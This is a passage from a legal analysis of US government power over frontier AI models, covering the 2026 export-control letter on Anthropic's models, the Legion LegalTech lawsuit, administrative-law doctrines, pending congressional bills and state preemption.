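On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Anthropic had restored access by July 1.

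### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines an export as either sending or transmitting an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* defines "technology" to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable answers a prompt depends on what the controlled item is, and Rozenshtein considers three candidates.

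The model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, fit the law best. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and sending a copy abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, though Trump's BIS abandoned the rule that May. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers and customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary users.

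A model's outputs do reach the user, so if Fable writes working code for a cyberattack, Anthropic has plainly released that code, which may count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would cover some dangerous answers but not a recipe or a contract summary. As the Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no category of output and no controlled item that the outputs would help to make.

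That leaves remote access, which is what the letter restricted. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that a foreign customer's use of software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, though with difficulty, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

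In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now, but Congress may amend a statute simply to settle a dispute about what it already means. Judge Katsas rejected a similar argument for that reason in the spinning mill case.

The government's best case starts with ECRA's broad definitions, which cover transmission "in any manner" and information in intangible form. BIS's earlier opinions concerned ordinary cloud software, whereas a frontier model can write new attack code on request. If a jailbreak defeats the filters, Anthropic cannot separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and officials could argue that only a ban on access will keep the dangerous ones from foreign users.

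Officials could also point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. A rival can acquire much of a model's ability this way without seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so. Finally, Congress listed protecting critical infrastructure from disruption among the purposes of export controls, and a concern about hacking fits that purpose.

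These arguments could justify keeping Fable from users in China or from accounts that send suspicious volumes of questions, but they are a much weaker case for barring a Canadian programmer in Toronto from using it. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but thinks it is far from clear that remote use of a model is an export.

### Applying the two tests

If the APA applied, a judge would look for the best reading of "export" and would probably find that a person who receives a model's answer has not received the model. The judge would give Lutnick's view little weight under Skidmore, because it departed from a position BIS had held since 2009 and he gave no reasons for it.

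The government's position is much better under ultra vires review, where the question is whether Lutnick broke a clear and mandatory limit. ECRA's definition of an export does not expressly exclude remote access.

A challenger would have a better chance contesting the procedure. The interim controls that Lutnick cited apply to technology "identified pursuant to" a process set out in the same section of ECRA, and that process must "include a notice and comment period" (text from FindLaw). The exemption from the APA does not remove this separate requirement. Four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the process in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

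Skipping a step that Congress required looks more like violating a specific command than reading "export" broadly does. The government could instead rely on the regulation about military intelligence, which has no such step. That regulation concerns particular countries, so it fits a worldwide ban poorly. But Katsas doubted that a company can win an ultra vires claim by showing that an agency broke its own regulations.

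The major questions doctrine might help a challenger more. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo 2026) considers whether the reasoning of the tariff case extends to ECRA, using the Biden administration's controls on chip sales to China as its example. Del Terzo follows Gorsuch's approach and asks what power the President would have left if the statute did not authorize the action. For civilian products the answer is none, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. On that view, ECRA is as vulnerable to the doctrine as the tariff statute was.

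Del Terzo also gives two reasons for caution. Congress passed ECRA to replace seventeen years of export controls under emergency powers, so it has already been more specific than it was in IEEPA. And where a technology has clear military uses, the President may have some authority as commander in chief. Fable is hard to classify as military or civilian, since law firms use it to draft documents and the government feared its use in cyberattacks.

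The June letter meets the first of the three triggers, because no administration had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It arguably meets the second, because an agency that controls exports had in effect decided which models Americans could use. Whether it meets the third is doubtful, because the order covered two models from one company for less than three weeks. A license requirement for every frontier model would easily meet the third trigger. Even then, three justices would exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine.

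The major questions doctrine and ultra vires review also treat a statute's silence in opposite ways. ECRA does not mention remote access, which is a reason to deny the government power over it under the major questions doctrine but a reason to let the order stand under ultra vires review. It is unsettled which approach a court would follow in an export-control case.

With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the government could easily identify an export, because publishing the weights online sends the item itself abroad. But the export regulations exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, and nobody can recall the copies. The Harvard Law Review links this exemption to First Amendment values. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path"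 to regulate these models.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

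Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from control. Press accounts of the complaint mention neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine, though both can apply to a claim that an agency has exceeded its statutory authority. Section 4821 would have been an obstacle to the APA argument. The IEEPA argument also looked difficult, because Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which has no protection for informational materials.

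No judge ruled on these issues. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case "was never just about Legion". A court can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur, but a party has to keep litigating it.

### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

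On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary testing framework. Developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The June letter made voluntary cooperation less of a free choice for developers. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler replied that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they don't cooperate voluntarily, S&P Global reports. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, the same day Lutnick partly lifted the ban on Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model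 Mythos to some US companies* describes the beginnings of a "new regulatory regime" in which the government controls the release of frontier models.

Control of this kind can escape judicial review entirely. If an official asks a developer to delay a model or limit who may use it, the developer knows that a letter could take the model off the market within hours, while a lawsuit could last months and would probably face the ultra vires standard. Agreeing would do less damage to its business. Once the developer agrees, there is no order for a judge to set aside, and a customer who wants the model can complain only about a private company's decision. If the government does send a letter, it can withdraw the letter before a court rules. Officials could therefore run what amounts to a licensing regime without any court deciding whether ECRA allows one.

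Some of the cooperation may be sincere. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Developers may also want to learn of dangerous flaws before their customers do. But outsiders cannot easily tell willing cooperation from fear, because the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The program also apparently leaves out open-weight models, including capable Chinese ones that many American startups use (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

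Ball's example of an official who tells a company to hold back a model until after an election would fit this arrangement well. A court is likely to rule on the government's power only if a developer refuses such a request, receives a letter, and continues its lawsuit after the government offers to withdraw the letter.

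## What Congress and the states can do

Congress could settle most of these disputes with an AI law, but no law can answer every question in advance. Justice Kagan raised this problem in January 2024, when the Supreme Court heard argument on whether to overrule *Chevron*. She asked the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed an AI statute. She said members of Congress could hardly see a week ahead on AI, so the statute would have gaps that someone would have to fill. She thought Congress would want people who understand AI, rather than judges, to fill them. Bullock reports her concern that without deference the government would be less able to "capture the opportunities, but also meet the challenges" of AI.

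Kagan dissented in Loper Bright, but the majority left Congress a way to get much of what she wanted. Congress can expressly authorize an agency to fill a particular gap in a statute. Bullock's example is a law directing the Commerce Department to use its discretion in defining "frontier model". A court would then decide only whether the department's definition fell within that discretion.

### A vague clause and an explicit one

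The wording of the grant makes a large difference. Suppose that Congress enacts this clause:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall take appropriate measures to ensure the safety of advanced artificial intelligence.

The Secretary then announces that nobody may release a frontier model without a license. "Appropriate" grants some discretion, so the Secretary has an argument under *Loper Bright*. But a judge would decide, without deferring to the Secretary, whether a license is the kind of "measure" Congress meant and which systems are "advanced". The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. Gorsuch would expect Congress to mention licenses if it wanted a licensing regime. Barrett might be more receptive to this claim than to one under the FTC Act, because Congress at least had AI in mind when it wrote the clause, but Congress still hasn't made the largest decision itself.

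Now suppose that Congress enacts this instead:

> No developer may release a covered model without a license from the Secretary of Commerce. A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary may raise or lower that number by rule, and may define "release", to cover models that could materially contribute to mass casualties and exclude others.

The second clause names the power, so a major questions challenge would have little basis. Developers can tell from the number who needs a license on the first day, and the Secretary can change it as training methods improve. The last words define the limit of that discretion for a court. If the Secretary lowered the threshold until it covered spelling checkers, a developer would probably win a challenge. But if the dispute were about two plausible thresholds, the court would ask only whether the Secretary had explained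 the choice.

Mark and Scher add that Congress need not list every policy it wants to allow, as long as the statute clearly puts the policy within the agency's authority. A careful drafter would therefore spell out the most contested powers, such as the power to ban publication of a model's weights, and leave testing methods to the agency.

Even careful drafters leave gaps. The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let an official raise the computing threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. A judge could easily infer that the bill means the twelfth paragraph, which defines a frontier model, because "l" is the twelfth letter. Other gaps will be harder to repair.

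### The outer limit

The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can delegate, requiring it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for giving the executive branch too much discretion, both times in 1935.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Court declined to make the nondelegation doctrine stricter. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress set no numerical cap on the payments and left the FCC to collect what was "sufficient". The challengers argued that this amounted to an unlimited power to tax. Kagan wrote for a 6-3 majority that Congress had done enough, because it had made clear what policy the FCC was to pursue and the limits of its authority. She read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC had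 to collect as much as the programs needed and no more.

The explicit clause above would very likely pass this test. The vague clause might too, since the Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest". But the Court expects more guidance when Congress delegates more power, and the power to license a whole industry is substantial. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in *Consumers' Research* and would hold Congress to a stricter rule. A drafter who wants their votes should have Congress itself decide that frontier models need a license and leave the agency to apply that decision.

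### Writing deference back into law

*Autopsy of a Doctrine* (Edmond, 2025) goes further than granting discretion over particular terms. It proposes that Congress put "*Chevron*-like deference" into the founding statute of a new AI agency. Courts would then have to accept the agency's reasonable readings of that statute.

A deference clause has an advantage over an ordinary grant of discretion because it covers gaps nobody foresaw. Congress can tell an agency to define "release" only if it realizes that the word will cause trouble. This is the strongest point in Edmond's favor and the most direct answer to Kagan's hypothetical.

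Congress can require courts to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute because *Loper Bright* did not rest on the Constitution. It would have to do so expressly, because the APA requires that of any later statute that departs from its rules on judicial review. Justice Thomas would probably still vote to strike down such a clause, and others might join him. Bullock notes that past attempts to restore *Chevron* for all agencies mostly failed, and thinks a provision limited to one agency or subject might be an easier compromise.

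A deference clause would also do little about the major questions doctrine. A court that expects Congress to clearly authorize a licensing regime is unlikely to accept a general instruction to defer as clear authorization. The clause would also let each new administration replace its predecessor's interpretations, as the FCC did with net neutrality. An explicit grant is safer for the most important powers, and Edmond's clause is more useful as a supplement for minor terms.

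### Rules that take a year

An agency with ample authority may still act too slowly, because developers may replace the models that prompted a rule before the rule is finished. Mark and Scher add up the review and comment periods for an important federal rule. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule. The agency must respond to the comments, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These periods total seven months to a year, not counting the time the agency takes to write the rule and respond to comments.

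Congress can shorten the rulemaking process by exempting a rule from White House review, setting a deadline that leaves no time for that review, or waiving the comment period. Without a waiver, agencies may still skip public comment for "good cause". Mark and Scher cite a 2003 rule on revoking the certificates of pilots considered security risks, where a federal appeals court accepted that waiting for comments would have been dangerous. But courts read this exception narrowly, and an agency that uses it for every new AI model will eventually lose in court.

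Rules made quickly are harder to defend in court. Public comments give an agency evidence to support its choices, and under Skidmore a judge gives more weight to an interpretation that the agency has studied thoroughly. It may be better to make the general rules slowly and give officials a separate, limited power to act in an emergency.

While it waits for Congress, the government can also use its purchasing power to influence AI developers, as Mark MacCarthy has suggested. An agency can require safety tests in a contract to buy a model even if it has no power to regulate the industry. In July 2025, President Trump similarly ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

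Conditions on federal purchases don't bind a developer that declines the contract, and publishers of free models may have no contract to lose. Courts have also objected when presidents used contracts to pursue wider aims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Atlanta applied the major questions doctrine to Biden's COVID-19 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees and found that the main procurement statute probably did not authorize it. Requiring the government's own copy of a model to pass a test is much closer to ordinary purchasing than requiring the developer to test everything it makes.

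### Four proposals

Congress has at least four proposals for a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The fourth is a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions.

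| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Who would test it | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, by emergency order | Licensed private organizations | Preempted in three areas in July; kept in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by refusing approval before release | Independent organizations | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce, if the model is unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Kept |
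| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Frontier AI laws mostly preempted |

The July text of FRONTIER is a good example of explicit delegation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Nobody could plausibly call that power unauthorized. A court would decide what "imminent" means, but whether a given model was that dangerous would be mostly a question of fact, and courts would review the Secretary's answer leniently.

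The text adapts less well to new technology. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator could not bring those models under the law. Judicial deference of any kind would not change this, because the text is clear.

The July version also restricts judicial review. A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional objections. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any judge examined the facts. But the developer could demand a hearing before the department and see the information behind the order, which Lutnick's letter did not offer.

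In exchange, the emergency power would become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order outside that procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The provision covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include the private pressure that worried Dean Ball. But officials who cited a smaller danger, or foreign access to military technology, could argue that the provision left their export powers intact. The right to sue belongs to the developer, so a customer like Legion LegalTech would gain little.

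FRONTIER's reliance on private evaluators raises a separate constitutional question, because Congress may not give government power to an unaccountable private body. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role in running the subsidy fund because the FCC kept the final say. The July text has a similar structure, since the evaluators would recommend corrections and report imminent dangers but only the Secretary could suspend a model. A version that let a private evaluator veto a release would be more vulnerable to challenge.

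MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. No existing domestic statute settles whether the government can require such approval. MONITOR should survive the major questions doctrine because Congress would have made that major decision itself. It should also survive the nondelegation doctrine, provided the bill specifies what a developer must show about a model to win approval.

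The SAFE draft raises harder questions under both doctrines. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them, even internally, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

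The bill would clearly authorize a limit on growth in capabilities, though such a limit would be unusual. A complete ban on automated research is less certain, because a developer could argue that a power to specify levels of oversight assumes that some automation may continue. If the sponsors want the center to have the power to impose a ban, they could settle the matter by adding a sentence that grants it. The center's authority over the pace of a whole industry would draw the most serious nondelegation challenge of the four. I do not expect that challenge to succeed under *Consumers' Research* if the final text ties the limits to defined dangers.

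 Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

Anthropic's draft would easily survive both tests because it delegates so little. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. That goes beyond *Loper Bright*, because judges would decide even factual questions for themselves, such as how dangerous a model was, which is close to the outcome Kagan feared. The draft also would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so any stronger federal rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim attributes these choices to Anthropic's experience with a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic has said it will revise the preemption language.

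Under both doctrines, a strict licensing law that spells out the powers it grants is therefore safer than a mild one that leaves them to inference. Clear drafting does not solve every constitutional problem, though. Mark and Scher warn that courts may treat a license requirement for releasing a model as a restraint on speech. They advise Congress to set clear standards, require quick decisions, give applicants access to a court, and make the government justify refusing a license.

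None of the proposals is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### State laws and state agencies

States do not have to wait for Congress to act. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute about federal agencies, and the major questions doctrine concerns power that Congress has delegated, so neither applies when a state agency enforces state law. State courts follow their own rules on deference to agencies, which vary by state. Florida's voters banned judicial deference to state agencies in 2018, while California's courts give an agency's reading more or less weight depending on the circumstances.

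State legislatures can also regulate directly, without delegating much. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A state department reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes, but the legislature decides whether to make them. New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws of their own.

A state law can still conflict with the Constitution or with a federal statute, and Congress can preempt it. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still have protected children, regulated businesses that use AI and applied general laws that do not target developers. The word "new" leaves a gap of the kind Kagan described. California could argue that SB 53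 was already in force and its obligations were therefore not new, although the ban on states "enforcing" such laws suggests that Congress meant to reach existing laws too. A court would decide the question without deferring to Commerce.

Preemption has divided people who otherwise want a federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called FRONTIER's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so many state laws. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in asking the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed. The argument for a single national rule is that developers sell the same model everywhere and cannot easily build one for each state. This argument is weaker when the national rule cannot adapt, as under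 Anthropic's draft.

### Can an agency preempt state AI laws?

In December 2025, after Congress had declined to preempt state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit them. The order directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It directed the FTC to explain when state laws requiring developers to alter a model's truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

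An executive order cannot give either agency new power. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the authority to act. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine therefore make it just as hard for an agency to preempt state AI regulation under an old statute as to regulate AI under one.

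The FCC has the weaker case. It regulates communications, and training an AI model is not a telecommunications service. One provision lets the FCC preempt state rules that prevent companies from offering such a service, but a law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans does not do that. Setting a national disclosure standard for AI would also be a new kind of power for the FCC, and a court might well treat it as a major question.

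Net neutrality is a close precedent. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down the part of the order that barred states from adopting similar ones. The FCC had given up its claim to regulate internet providers in that way, and the court held that the agency could not stop states from doing so without some authority of its own.

The FTC at least has a statute that covers AI companies. If a state required a chatbot to tell customers something false, the company could argue that it could not obey both laws. But most state AI laws do not require false statements. A developer that adjusts a hiring model to reduce racial bias, and says so, has not obviously deceived anyone. An FTC policy statement would not bind a court either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's announcement that its drug labeling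 rules preempted state lawsuits, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without asking for comments. The FTC could expect no more deference after *Loper Bright* (2024).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. Its position is a little too broad when applied to agencies, because a valid federal agency rule overrides a conflicting state law. But the argument is strong against an agency that has no AI statute authorizing it to act.

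The December order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws the department considers too burdensome. A state that wants the funds might weaken its law even if no court has found the law preempted. The state could instead sue, arguing that Congress set the conditions for the broadband program and never authorized one about AI.
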